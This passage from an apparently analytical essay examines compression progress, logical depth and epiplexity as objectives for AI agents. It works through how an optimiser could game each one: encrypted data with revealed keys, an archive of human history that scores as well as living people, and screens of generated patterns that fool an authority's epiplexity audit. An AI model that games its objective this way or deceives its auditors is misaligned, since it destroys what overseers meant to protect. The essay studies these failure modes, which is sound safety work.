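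The weights would stop the agent from earning reward openly from a box of encrypted ones, but somebody has to decide what belongs in each class of data. Suppose a designer gives full weight to photographs of fens and none to anything else. The agent could fit its camera with a filter that replaces the last binary digit of each shade of grey with a pseudorandom digit. Each shade changes by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture still looks like a fen. When the filter reveals its seed, the agent saves about a million bits, one for each square metre. It could repeat this with the same photograph and a new seed even after draining the fen.

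To prevent this, the designer would have to specify which photographs are genuine and which fen they must show for that fen to survive. The weights would then contain a list of what to protect, and the reward for compression was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

Another repair fixes the test data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, let the agent learn from whatever it likes but measure its progress on a separate set of data that it can neither choose nor alter. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the average number of bits that a model $\theta$ needs for an item of these data. If the agent earns every decrease in $\mathcal{E}$ and pays for every increase, its total reward after $T$ steps is

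$$\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T).$$

The intermediate terms in the total reward cancel, so the agent cannot gain reward by forgetting a pattern and learning it again. It gets no reward for studying encrypted patterns unless doing so helps with the sealed test data. In experiments with small grid puzzles, progress on the agent's own stream of data overstated progress on the sealed test data by a factor of about 40.

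The guarantee weakens if the sealed set is a small sample and the model is powerful enough to memorise it. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a sample of 24 items, its loss on that sample fell by 2.39, but its loss on fresh data rose by 1.50.

A large sealed set of fen photographs would block both the device and the filter, but someone still has to choose the set, and it cannot protect the fen. The set is secure because the agent cannot change it, so draining the fen would leave every photograph unchanged. Once the agent had learned all it could from the photographs, it would have no further reason to keep the fen.

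Schmidhuber's original reward has the same gap even if the agent never thinks of encryption, because the agent's record of its observations stays in memory after the things it observed are gone. A blogger in the audience made a related complaint in The New Atlantis, that fractals may explain the appeal of a Jackson Pollock painting, but people admire the painting and not the equations. An agent that valued only discovering the equations could destroy the painting afterwards without losing anything it valued.

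### Recent progress as a guide to future progress

An agent learns how much compression progress an object offers only by studying it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether the agent can use its past progress to choose what to study next. They pair a new object with the agent's compressed history, track the length of the shortest program for the pair as the permitted running time grows, and count each drop in length as a discovery.

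Their main result is that the probability of another drop roughly halves with each additional bit of *stagnation length*, the distance in model complexity that the search has covered since the last drop. This holds whether the data come from random typing (the length prior) or from running randomly typed programs (the algorithmic prior), up to a factor that grows at most as a power of the length of the data. The size and number of earlier drops matter very little.

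If the current description is 101 bits longer than the complexity that the search has reached, another drop is about 100 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, both the probability and the expected progress are close to zero.

The proofs use a time scale that grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length on three simple kinds of universal computer, with a limit of 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs on the first, 34 million on the second and 2.3 billion on the third. The average remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last discovery grew, although the speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in theory.

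These results help an agent decide when to give up on an object, but they don't answer Yudkowsky and Rayhawk's objection. The theorems describe objects drawn at random from a prior, whereas the agent in the objection builds its own. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count an object as most interesting if it makes possible new descriptions of what the agent has already seen, and a revealed key does that. If the device reveals a key every minute, its last success is always recent, so an agent that followed their advice would keep returning to it.

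Their closing discussion contains a better argument for leaving a fen alone. They suggest that biological systems may offer an almost endless supply of regularities, with each discovery exposing new puzzles. An agent that expected this would have a reason to keep the fen for study, but only until it found something that gave more reward per bit, such as the device, which gives nearly the maximum.

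Herrmann and Schmidhuber also discuss asking a language model what people would find worthwhile, which is one way to obtain the weights that Looks called for. They accept that this has worked in practice, but doubt that it will generalise, because a machine may learn nothing from data that would teach a person something. Their doubt is reasonable given that they want systems that can keep learning without human filtering. But an agent that judged data only by what it could learn from them would have no grounds for preferring the fen to the device.

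## Logical depth and the proposal to preserve human history

Yudkowsky's device can encrypt a row of ones in a fraction of a second, whereas the plants of a fen took billions of years to evolve. Compression progress does not reflect this difference. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does, called *logical depth*. Roughly, an object's logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description.

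*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes Bennett's example of a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table has no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. A record of coin tosses has far more information but saves no work. Bennett therefore proposed depth as a formal measure of value.

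### Running time and significance

The simplest definition, the running time of the shortest program, is unstable. A program that is one bit longer may be a billion times faster, and switching to another programming language can change which of the two is shorter. Bennett therefore added a *significance* parameter $s$. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, gives the depth of a string $x$ as

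$$D_s(x)=\min\{T(p): U(p)=x,\ |p|-|p^*|<s\},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $T(p)$ is the running time of the program $p$, and $p^*$ is the shortest program that outputs $p$ itself. Depth is thus the running time of the fastest program for $x$ that has fewer than $s$ bits of redundancy. Bennett thinks of programs as explanations of how $x$ came about, and of redundant bits as ad hoc assumptions.

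The fastest way to produce the first million binary digits of π is to copy them out. But the copying program is a million bits long and a short program can generate it, so it doesn't count when $s$ is 1,000. Any program that counts has to calculate most of the digits.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them as fast as a computer can write. A million coin tosses are also shallow. They have no redundancy, so their shortest description is a copy of the tosses, and printing it takes no calculation. Depth therefore gives low scores to both the car park and the random tiles, whereas a measure that rewarded large files or small files would give one of them a high score.

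### The slow growth law

Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He states this *slow growth law* in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012).

The first part follows from joining two programs together. Suppose that $p$ produces $x$ quickly and has little redundancy, and that a short program $q$ quickly turns $x$ into $y$. Running $p$ and then $q$ produces $y$ quickly. The joined program is longer than $p$ by only $|q|$ bits and a few fixed instructions, so it can't have much more redundancy. Apart from a small overhead in running time,

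$$D_{s+|q|+c}(y)\le D_s(x)+T(q),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $T(q)$ is the time that $q$ takes on $x$.

The law settles what happens to the records of the fen.

| Record | Fastest program that counts | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey site | repeats one shade | time to write the record |
| Random tiles | copies the record | time to write the record |
| Pseudorandom tiles | runs the generator on its seed | seconds |
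| Photograph encrypted with a 256-bit key | recreates the photograph, then encrypts it | about that of the photograph |
| Photograph encrypted with a one-time pad | copies the record | time to write the record |

The fourth row holds because decryption is fast and needs only a short program, so a shallow encrypted file could only decrypt to a shallow photograph. The landowner who encrypts a deep record and deletes the key can therefore still satisfy a rule about depth.

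A more serious gap is that depth hardly changes when someone makes or destroys copies. In Bennett's example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile broth greatly increases the flask's depth, but the billions of descendants that then fill it add very little. He remarks that a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history of life. This insensitivity to copies is sensible in a measure of evidence, but it means that a landowner could destroy most of a fen, keep one sedge in a freezer and lose only the depth that the sedge didn't share.

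The minimum would also be difficult to enforce. According to Bennett, one can prove with exponential effort that an object is deep, but one cannot prove that it is shallow, so an inspector could never prove that a developer had fallen below the minimum.

### An ethics of organised complexity

In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye, who had searched with Zenil for natural programming languages, base a moral theory on logical depth. They wanted a standard of value that any agent, including robots and extraterrestrials, could apply to any object. They propose three imperatives. The first is to preserve organised complexity, which they measure by logical depth. The second is to increase it, and the third is to promote whatever preserves and increases it, such as libraries and a stable climate.

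They reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings score highest. They also reject measures based on energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the flow of energy through each unit of mass, which would make a painting worthless, since no energy flows through it. Another measure counts the solar energy that went into making something, which would give an aluminium ingot a high value. Depth does not depend on an observer's interpretation of the object, and it gives more value to things that would be harder to rebuild. It also agrees with common judgements about symphonies, scientific theories and endangered species.

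Vidal and Delahaye admit that nobody can compute depth in general and that researchers have only begun to approximate it. They think a person's depth is clearly very high, but give no figure for a person, a species or a fen. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether the theory ranks these things above a long calculation.

One exception in the proposal allows people to delete data that are easy to reconstruct, such as the tables of prime numbers that mathematicians compiled by hand in the nineteenth century. Computers made those tables dispensable, though the tables themselves had not changed. A machine with much faster computers and good models could use the same reasoning to justify deleting anything it believed it could simulate.

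### Adding up the depth of parts

The theory needs a rule for combining the depths of many objects. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components $C_1,\dots,C_n$ and list five possible goals without choosing between them. The *global* goal is to maximise the depth of everything taken together, and the *additive* goal is to maximise the sum of the separate depths:

$$D(C_1+\dots+C_n)\qquad\text{or}\qquad D(C_1)+\dots+D(C_n).$$

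The paper's example is a library with two identical books. Under the global goal, the second book adds almost nothing, because a program that has produced one copy can quickly produce another. The second book counts in full under the additive goal if each book is treated as a component.

The total under the additive goal can be inflated by splitting one component into many. Suppose a fen has depth $d$, almost all of it due to the evolutionary history that every sedge shares. The total is $d$ if the fen counts as one component, but about $100d$ if a surveyor divides it into 100 plots that each contain sedges. The owner can then drain 99 plots, divide the last one into 100 smaller plots and still have a total of about $100d$. Fixing the boundaries in advance would prevent this, but the owner could still keep the total near $100d$ by paving all the original plots and burying a preserved sedge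 in each.

The global goal blocks both tricks, since neither boundaries nor copies affect it. But it also permits destroying almost every copy. Vidal and Delahaye accept part of this, saying that destroying one of 100 copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. Their third imperative gives some reason to keep spares, because copies help people create new things. The number of newts it would protect depends on what further complexity they would help produce.

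Under the global goal, very deep objects can also make the contribution of others negligible. The combined depth of two unrelated objects is at least the depth of the deeper one and at most roughly the sum of their depths. If one has a depth of $10^{18}$ steps and the other $10^{12}$, losing the second lowers the combined depth by at most about one part in a million.

The remaining goals are to raise the lowest component, raise the highest, and maximise the product of all of them. Each depends on the components' separate scores, so the choice of boundaries can affect these goals too.

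### The blockchain as a deep object

Vidal and Delahaye give the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions, as an example of something with both logical depth and value. They say its great depth makes it almost impossible to forge.

A long blockchain is deep under this definition, as they claim. To add a block of transactions, a computer has to find a number that gives the block a *hash*, a short scrambled digest, below a set threshold. The only known way is to try one number after another. Suppose a block takes $2^{80}$ attempts on average. A program that copies the answer has about 80 redundant bits, because a shorter program could leave them out and repeat the search. With $s=1{,}000$, a program can have at most 1,000 redundant bits, so for a chain of 1,000 blocks it can copy at most 12 answers. It has to search for the other 988, which takes about $10^{27}$ attempts.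 A single block is shallow at this significance, because a program can copy its answer and stay within the limit.

Mining a blockchain consists of guessing numbers, and logical depth counts each step of this work the same as a step of any other calculation. The slow growth law means that producing a new blockchain takes a lot of computation, but copying an existing one still takes little. If a rule required a site to keep a minimum depth, the owner of a fen could drain it and comply by leaving a hard drive there with a copy of a blockchain whose depth exceeded the minimum. If the rule measured the depth of the whole world instead, the extra copy wouldn't help. An agent told to increase the world's depth could still cover the fen with mining computers, and whether it would gain by doing so depends on figures that nobody has.

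### A machine that preserves human history

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* was posted in 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. It suggests logical depth as the goal for a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at optimising whatever function its makers give it. The author wanted a function that would keep human history going and would not require a definition of human values.

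The proposal uses *relative depth*. $D(x/w)$ is the time needed to produce $x$ when the computer also has $w$, counting only programs with little redundancy relative to $w$. Let $u$ be a description of the universe and $h$ a record of humanity up to the present. The first version told the machine to maximise

$$f(u)=\frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}.$$

The ratio is close to 1 whenever $h$ is useless for producing $u$, although the author hoped it would favour calculations that take human history as their input. A universe containing only zeros therefore scores about 1, which the author believed to be the maximum.

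During the discussion the author noticed a mistake and tried $(D(h)+D(u/h))/D(u)$ instead. This is worse, because a blank universe has a tiny denominator while $D(h)$ stays in the numerator. The third attempt became the basis of a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h).$$

The proposed quantity is the computing time that a record of humanity saves someone who wants to reproduce the universe. It is close to zero for a blank universe.

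The author defended $g$ by comparing two futures of equal depth, one in which human life and culture continue for a few thousand years and one in which crystals and self-replicating machines have replaced them. The fastest way to produce the human future is to continue the processes recorded in $h$, so $D(u/h)$ is much smaller than $D(u)$. For the other future, $h$ doesn't help, so the two terms are equal and $g$ is zero. The author also expected $h$ to include human values, since it would cover DNA, brains and culture, even if nobody could point to the part that encoded them. The author claimed only that the machine would keep humanity in existence, not that it would create a utopia.

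### Depth hidden by a one-time pad

A commenter, Manfred, attacked the first version with a one-time pad. Suppose $h$ includes a billion random digits. The supercontroller calculates a billion-digit string $w$ of depth $10^{20}$, encrypts it with the random digits, and fills the universe with the result. Without $h$, this universe looks like pure noise that a program can only copy out, so its depth is only about $10^9$ steps. Given $h$, a much shorter program can calculate $w$ and apply the pad, so the copying program no longer counts. The relative depth is therefore about $10^{20}$, and $f$ is about $10^{11}$ instead of at most 1.

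The author replied that a random string should not affect the depth of anything, and that $h$ is deep, not random. The first point is true of objects unrelated to the string, but this universe was built from it. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives the same construction as an example of two shallow objects that are deep relative to each other. The second point doesn't help, since a deep record of humanity can still include random data such as lottery results.

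The change to $g$ does defeat the attack. The padded universe now scores $10^9-10^{20}$, far below zero.

### Testing the hashing attack

Another commenter claimed to have worked out what $g$ would do: the machine would run $h$ through a hash function repeatedly and tile the universe with the result. Password software uses repeated hashing for *key stretching*, which makes guesses slow to check. The author doubted that this would work, and said it depended on whether the hashed value was algorithmically random. Someone also objected that hashing once and tiling would give only limited depth, and the reply was that the machine would keep hashing.

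Neither side did the calculation, but the definition of depth is enough to do it, assuming that the hash function has no shortcuts.

Suppose first that the machine hashes $h$ a trillion times and tiles the universe with the final value, which is 256 bits long. A program can simply contain those 256 bits and repeat them. It has at most about 256 redundant bits, so it counts toward the depth at any significance level well above 256 bits. The universe is therefore shallow with or without $h$, and $g$ is about zero.

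Recording every intermediate value makes the universe deep, but $g$ is still about zero. A program without $h$ can start from a copy of the first value and calculate the rest, which takes as long as starting from $h$.

The attack works if the machine feeds all of $h$ into the hash at every step. Suppose the shortest program for $h$ has $10^{15}$ bits and the machine records $10^{13}$ values, which take up $2.56\times10^{15}$ bits. A program that copies the values is now too long to count, because one that reconstructs $h$ and repeats the hashing is less than half as long. A computer that isn't given $h$ has to produce it first, so $g$ is about $D(h)$. The author was therefore right about the attack as stated, but a modified form gives a high score to a universe with no people and no readable trace of them.

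An easier way to get the same score is to encrypt $h$ with a short key, delete the key and destroy everything else. The encrypted file is about as deep as $h$ by the slow growth law, and anyone who has $h$ can produce the file quickly.

### Why an archive is enough

No universe can do much better than these. One way to produce $u$ is to produce $h$ first and then go from $h$ to $u$. Leaving the significance parameter aside for the moment, this gives

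$$D(u)\lesssim D(h)+D(u/h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g(u)\lesssim D(h).$$

The machine reaches this ceiling by storing a copy of $h$. The archive has depth $D(h)$, but someone who already has $h$ can produce the archive in the time it takes to copy $h$. The table uses assumed values of $10^{30}$ steps for the depth of $h$ and $10^{18}$ steps for copying it.

| Universe | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | $g(u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
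| Crystals unrelated to humanity | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | 0 |
| Humanity continues, adding $10^{32}$ steps | $10^{30}+10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Archive of $h$, no people | $10^{30}$ | $10^{18}$ | just under $10^{30}$ |
| Encrypted archive, key deleted | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{18}$ | just under $10^{30}$ |

The author's comparison between the human future and the crystals is correct, but the machine has other options. Everything people do after the date of $h$ adds equally to both terms and cancels. Living people can also burn libraries and forget languages, which lowers the score if the parts of $h$ lost this way exist nowhere else. A machine unsure what people would do could therefore prefer the archive.

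One commenter on the first post asked why the machine would not scan everyone's brain, store the data in a secure facility and kill all living people. The author answered that starting over would waste humanity's computational gains. The author added that storing people to protect them from shocks until a safer time would be like freezing patients until doctors find a cure, and would still count as maintaining human existence. But doctors freeze patients to revive them later, and $g$ gives no reward for revival.

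The author came close to identifying the ceiling on $g$ in another reply. A commenter had suggested putting people in stasis and heating the moon to raise $D(u)$. The author correctly answered that heat raises entropy, not depth, and suggested that freezing humanity and filling space with fractal machinery would be a better attack. The author estimated $D(u/h)$ for that universe at about $D(u)-D(h)$. Putting this into the formula gives $g=D(h)$, which is also the highest value a flourishing civilisation can reach.

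Other commenters worried that the fastest calculation of a human future would bypass human brains, which are inefficient computers. The author suggested measuring depth on a universal machine that simulates physics, so that no program could run faster than physics allows. But the calculation could still bypass people, because the simulated physical world can include a computer that takes the shortcut.

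The second post also proposes replacing the minimum running time with an average over all programs for $u$, with more weight on simpler ones. With the usual weight of $2^{-|p|}$, this average is infinite for every universe, so the difference between two such averages is undefined. The average is infinite because we can modify any program to wait $2^m$ steps before stopping. Specifying $m$ adds only about $2\log_2 m$ bits to the program, which divides its weight by about $m^2$, while its running time grows by at least $2^m$.

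### When the ceiling fails

The inequality left out the significance parameter. Joining a program for $h$ to a program that leads from $h$ to $u$ also adds their redundancies. If each has just under $s$ redundant bits, the joined program may have nearly $2s$, in which case it doesn't count toward the depth of $u$ at significance $s$.

For example, let $s$ be 1,000, and suppose a simple rule defines 1,200 patternless binary digits, each taking a separate calculation of $t$ steps. The record $h$ includes the first 600 and is otherwise shallow. A program for $h$ can copy those digits with only 600 redundant bits, so $D_s(h)$ includes none of the calculations. Suppose the supercontroller then calculates the other 600 digits and stores them beside $h$. A program that has $h$ can copy the new digits, again with only 600 redundant bits, but a program without $h$ can copy at most 999 of the 1,200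 and has to calculate at least 201. The score is then about $201t$, although $D_s(h)$ is only the time to write down $h$.

How much a small change in significance affects depth depends on the string. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove that there is an infinite sequence of strings along which depth grows faster than any computable function, but becomes computable when the significance parameter is raised by a single bit.

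The argument can also fail under an earlier definition of Bennett's, which counts a program only if it is within $s$ bits of the shortest program for the same output. If the universe has lost most of $h$, a program that rebuilds $h$ before producing $u$ contains information not needed to produce $u$, and it may be too long to count. Bennett's final definition avoids this because it excludes a program only if the program itself has much redundancy.

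These exceptions allow scores above $D(h)$, but they don't give the machine a reason to keep people alive. In the example, the extra score comes from 600 stored digits.

### Protecting the record

One commenter asked why anyone who could specify $h$ would bother with depth, instead of telling the machine not to let $h$ cease to exist. The author answered that describing everything that might matter about humanity is easier than identifying its essence. That is a fair reason to use a large record, but it supports the simpler instruction equally well. Both instructions also protect the record, which can outlast the people it describes.

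The first post suggests updating $h$ as history goes on. This would change the incentives, because the ceiling $D(h)$ would rise whenever the record became deeper, and a machine that had killed everyone would have no new human history to add. But if the machine also controlled what went into the record, it could still raise its score by running a slow calculation, such as mining a blockchain, and entering the results as human achievements.

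## Epiplexity: structure as seen by a limited observer

Logical depth gives a high score to any calculation that takes long enough, including guessing numbers for a blockchain. *Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, instead uses running time as a limit. Finzi and colleagues introduced it in January 2026 to measure how much structure, excluding randomness, an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. They wanted to compare training data for AI models and did not propose it for conservation, but it is worth testing there because it gives low scores to uniformity, to noise and, in practice, to encrypted files.

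### Choosing the program

The observer is a program $P$ that has to finish within $T$ steps. For any possible record $x$ it must be able to calculate a probability $P(x)$, and it must also be able to generate random records with those probabilities. An ideal code that uses these probabilities needs $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits for the record. The best program makes its own length plus the expected length of the code as small as possible:

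$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The average is over the records $X$ that the source might produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$. The expected length of the code is the *time-bounded entropy*, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$.

Suppose a detector in a forest records whether a bird is calling, once a second for a million seconds, and each reading matches the previous one 90 percent of the time. A 100-bit program that treats the readings as coin tosses encodes them in a million bits. A 300-bit program that predicts repetition encodes them in about 469,000 bits, so its total of program plus encoded data is smaller. If nothing else in the readings is predictable, a longer program would add to the total without shortening the encoded data. The epiplexity is therefore the length of the second program, 300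 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is the length of its encoded data, about 469,000 bits.

Sophistication also divides a description into two parts, but adding a time limit to it does not work. Finzi and colleagues point out that one short interpreter, which runs any other program and stops it at the time limit, could then serve as the model for every record, so all records would score about the same. The interpreter cannot serve as the model for epiplexity, because that model must calculate the probability of any record within the time limit, and the interpreter would first have to search for a short program that produces the record.

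### Noise and encrypted files

The developer's random tiles now score close to zero. No program can predict them better than a very short one that gives every record the same probability, so all 8 million bits count as time-bounded entropy.

Pseudorandom tiles score close to zero too. Suppose that a generator $G$ stretches a random seed $U_k$ of $k$ bits to $n$ bits, and that $\varepsilon(k)$ is the best advantage of any efficient test against it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for time limits that grow as a power of $n$,

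$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k)<H_T(G(U_k))\le n+c,\qquad S_T(G(U_k))\le c+n\varepsilon(k),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The time-bounded entropy must be close to $n$ because a program that gave short codes to the output would break the generator, as a good compressor would. Since the program that treats everything as random already achieves a total of about $n$, the best program can't be much longer than that one.

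The same argument applies to a photograph encrypted with a random key. The landowner who encrypted the photograph of the fen and deleted the key kept nearly the whole score under sophistication and logical depth, but loses it under epiplexity.

This result depends on treating the key as random. If the key is fixed in advance, one of the programs the definition considers contains the key. That program runs quickly, and the definition limits only a program's running time, not the time needed to find it. A collection of encrypted photographs could then have about the same epiplexity as the originals. Finzi and colleagues use a fixed key in a similar way to prove that data with growing epiplexity exist. An authority that estimates the score by training a neural network avoids the problem, since training has no practical way to find a 256-bit key.

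### Estimating the score from a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would overstate what it had learned, because a huge network trained on very little data still has huge weights. They look at the training process instead. Before each training step $i$, they record how many bits the current network $P_i$ needs for the next piece of data $Z_i$, and subtract what the final network $P_M$ would need:

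$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Bigl(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Bigr).$$

The estimate is the area between the network's training loss curve and its final level. If a network trains on a million pixels with an average loss of 6 bits per pixel and a final loss of 5, the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for constant data because the loss drops almost at once, and almost zero for random data because the loss never drops.

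They repeat this for networks of different sizes and keep the one with the shortest total description within a computing budget. The budget covers both training and use. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (small pieces of data) and applying it to $\mathcal{D}$ tokens takes about $6ND+2N\mathcal{D}$ operations.

The area is a rough estimate. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may not be an upper bound itself, and there is no proof that a program of that length would run within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The rough estimate is typically several times larger, though the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order.

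### What scores high

Finzi and colleagues compared noise with learnable patterns using cellular automata with different update rules. They gave a network a row of 64 cells and trained it to predict the row 48 steps later. The network learned everything quickly under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, but it learned nothing under the chaotic rule 30. Under rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, it kept improving as it trained.

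They also trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small greyscale images. The table combines these results with the theorems.

| Data | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or repeating | very low | very low |
| Random or pseudorandom | close to the maximum | very low |
| Rule 30 | close to the maximum | very low |
| Rule 54 | moderate | high |
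| Greyscale images | over 99 percent of the total | lowest of the three collections |
| Chess games | most of the total | between images and text |
| Web text | most of the total | highest of the three collections |

For larger collections they used published scaling laws, in which the part of the loss due to limited data falls as $(D_0/D)^\beta$. With ample computing power, the estimated epiplexity of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches

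$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}.$$

The fitted constants give about 90 billion bits of epiplexity for a trillion tokens of text, but only 5 billion for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. That ranking makes sense for training a language model. It is a concern for someone guarding a forest with cameras, because text could be valued above the trees.

### Replacing the forest with screens

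Suppose an authority trains a network on a year of video from a forest and requires an estimated epiplexity of at least 10 million bits. An agent that wants the timber cuts down the trees and puts a screen in front of the camera. Static would fail the test, so the agent shows something the network can learn.

Each frame shows a number between 1 and 16,777,216 and a black or white square. The number is random, but the same number always appears with the same colour. The first time a number appears, the network can only guess the colour, so its loss is 1 bit. Once it has memorised the colour, the loss is zero. At 30 frames a second, each number appears about 56 times in a year, so a network large enough to memorise all the colours ends with almost no loss on them. The area under the loss curve is at least 16.8 million bits, well above the floor. Predicting the numbers never gets easier, so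 they add nothing to the area.

The agent doesn't have to store the colours, because it can generate them from a 256-bit seed. This version would fail under the exact definition, since a short program could contain the seed and calculate every colour. But the authority has only the estimate from training.

The authority might reject this as rote learning and test the network on numbers it had never seen. The agent could then switch to rule 54. There are $2^{64}$ possible starting rows, so the network almost never sees the same one twice and has to learn patterns that apply to new rows. The agent could also play chess against itself and show the network the games, which is how Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. The rules take a few hundred bytes, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters.

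Finzi and colleagues see it as an advantage of epiplexity that a short program can create so much to learn, because this explains why synthetic data can improve a model. They think it likely, but haven't proved, that the length of the program that generates data sets no fixed limit on the data's epiplexity, even for an observer with more computing time than the generator. Their existence theorem guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the record's length, so the evidence that easily generated substitutes can score high comes from the experiments.

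### When the agent computes more than the observer

A further experiment with Rule 54 varied the observer's computing budget and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while the other wrote out 16 rows on the way, each four steps after the last. With a small budget, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network gave the shorter description and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that network had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

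A powerful agent can exploit this gap. It runs the rule, which takes almost no computation for an agent of its size, and shows only the results from many steps later to an authority whose network is too small to run the rule itself. The authority then measures a lot of structure in data that the agent knows was generated by a few lines of code.

The agent can also adjust the difficulty. In another test, the network had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Hiding cells raised the epiplexity because the network had to infer them, but the computation this needed grew exponentially with the number hidden. An agent that knows the authority's budget can hide as many cells as the network can infer within it. If the agent hides too many, the data looks like noise to the network and the score collapses.

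Giving the authority a larger compute budget would expose some of these substitutes. It would not necessarily lower the forest's score, because Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data. They mention that enough computation might allow a much simpler description, such as a simulation from the laws of physics, but they think no physically possible observer could do that much computation.

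*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies the measure to markets and argues that data from a simulated financial crisis may have high epiplexity for an observer who sees only the prices, but that this can fall sharply once the observer also has the simulator's code. An authority could therefore demand the code behind any generated data. This would work against the coloured squares, because the generator and its seed predict every one of them. It would do little against rule 54, because the network may already have the rule but lack the time to apply it. An agent that passes a screen off as a forest is also unlikely to hand over the code.

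### Changing the survey

An owner can also raise the score by adding photographs, without replacing any. For large collections, the estimate grows with the number of tokens. With the constants for 32-by-32 images, doubling the number of photographs raises the estimate by 52 percent, so the score could then fall by a third before reaching the old floor.

Changing the file format also changes the result. One common method converts images into a learned vocabulary of visual codes before training. For a trillion tokens, the formula then gives about 14 billion bits instead of 5 billion bits, though the comparison is inexact because a code can cover several pixels.

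Epiplexity can depend on the order of the data, whereas Shannon entropy is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board before the moves. Working out the moves from the board takes much more inference than working out the board from the moves. The board-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared at small computing budgets. A surveyor might likewise raise the epiplexity of forest data by filing each photograph before the weather records that help to explain it.

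Noguer i Alonso lists abuse of this dependence on representation as one of the measure's failure modes. As with similarity tables, the authority has to fix in advance the network, the computing budget, the file format, and the order and number of photographs.

### Training a generator to raise epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) have already built a system that creates its own data to raise epiplexity, described in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It used two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy, the generator, wrote text, and the other, the learner, trained on it. The generator earned a reward when training on a new batch lowered the learner's loss on that batch and a sample of earlier ones. This is close to Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, except that the agent also writes the history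 it compresses.

Two simpler rewards failed. One favored predictable text and produced heavy repetition, with 47 percent of four-word sequences repeated, compared with 3 percent in real text. The other was based only on the current batch and produced text close to noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems and rose steadily during training.

The learner nevertheless became slightly worse at predicting human-written text. Its perplexity on web text, for which lower is better, rose from 24.7 to 27.4, compared with 26.6 after training on text from an unrewarded generator. On a set of language tasks, the epiplexity-trained learner averaged 76.7 after further training, against 76.0 for the learner with the unrewarded generator and 73.9 for the original model. Su and colleagues call these results preliminary because the differences between generators were small compared with the random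 variation. They also acknowledge that they rewarded a proxy and have no proof that maximising it maximises true epiplexity.

The experiment shows an optimiser raising its score with material it made itself, while the learner drifted away from the human writing that both copies had started from. The generator had no forest to destroy and controlled only its own text.

Other work suggests that epiplexity is better at separating broad kinds of data than at choosing between close alternatives. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) measured the output of 26 programs that generate synthetic training data. Programs whose output had higher epiplexity tended to produce better language models after further training on real text, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity. Time-bounded entropy was almost unrelated to the results. But in two of three automated searches for better programs, the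 final program led to a better model than an earlier one whose output had higher epiplexity. Epiplexity might therefore distinguish a forest from a car park but fail to detect the loss of half the forest's species.

Fixing every detail of the survey would not remove the screens. The authority could add a second test that requires a network trained on the old forest to predict the new video as well as it predicted the old. Chess games and coloured squares would fail because they look nothing like a forest. But the second test measures likeness instead of structure, and the agent could pass both tests by playing a recording made before it felled the trees.

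## Trained agents rewarded for complexity, novelty or diversity

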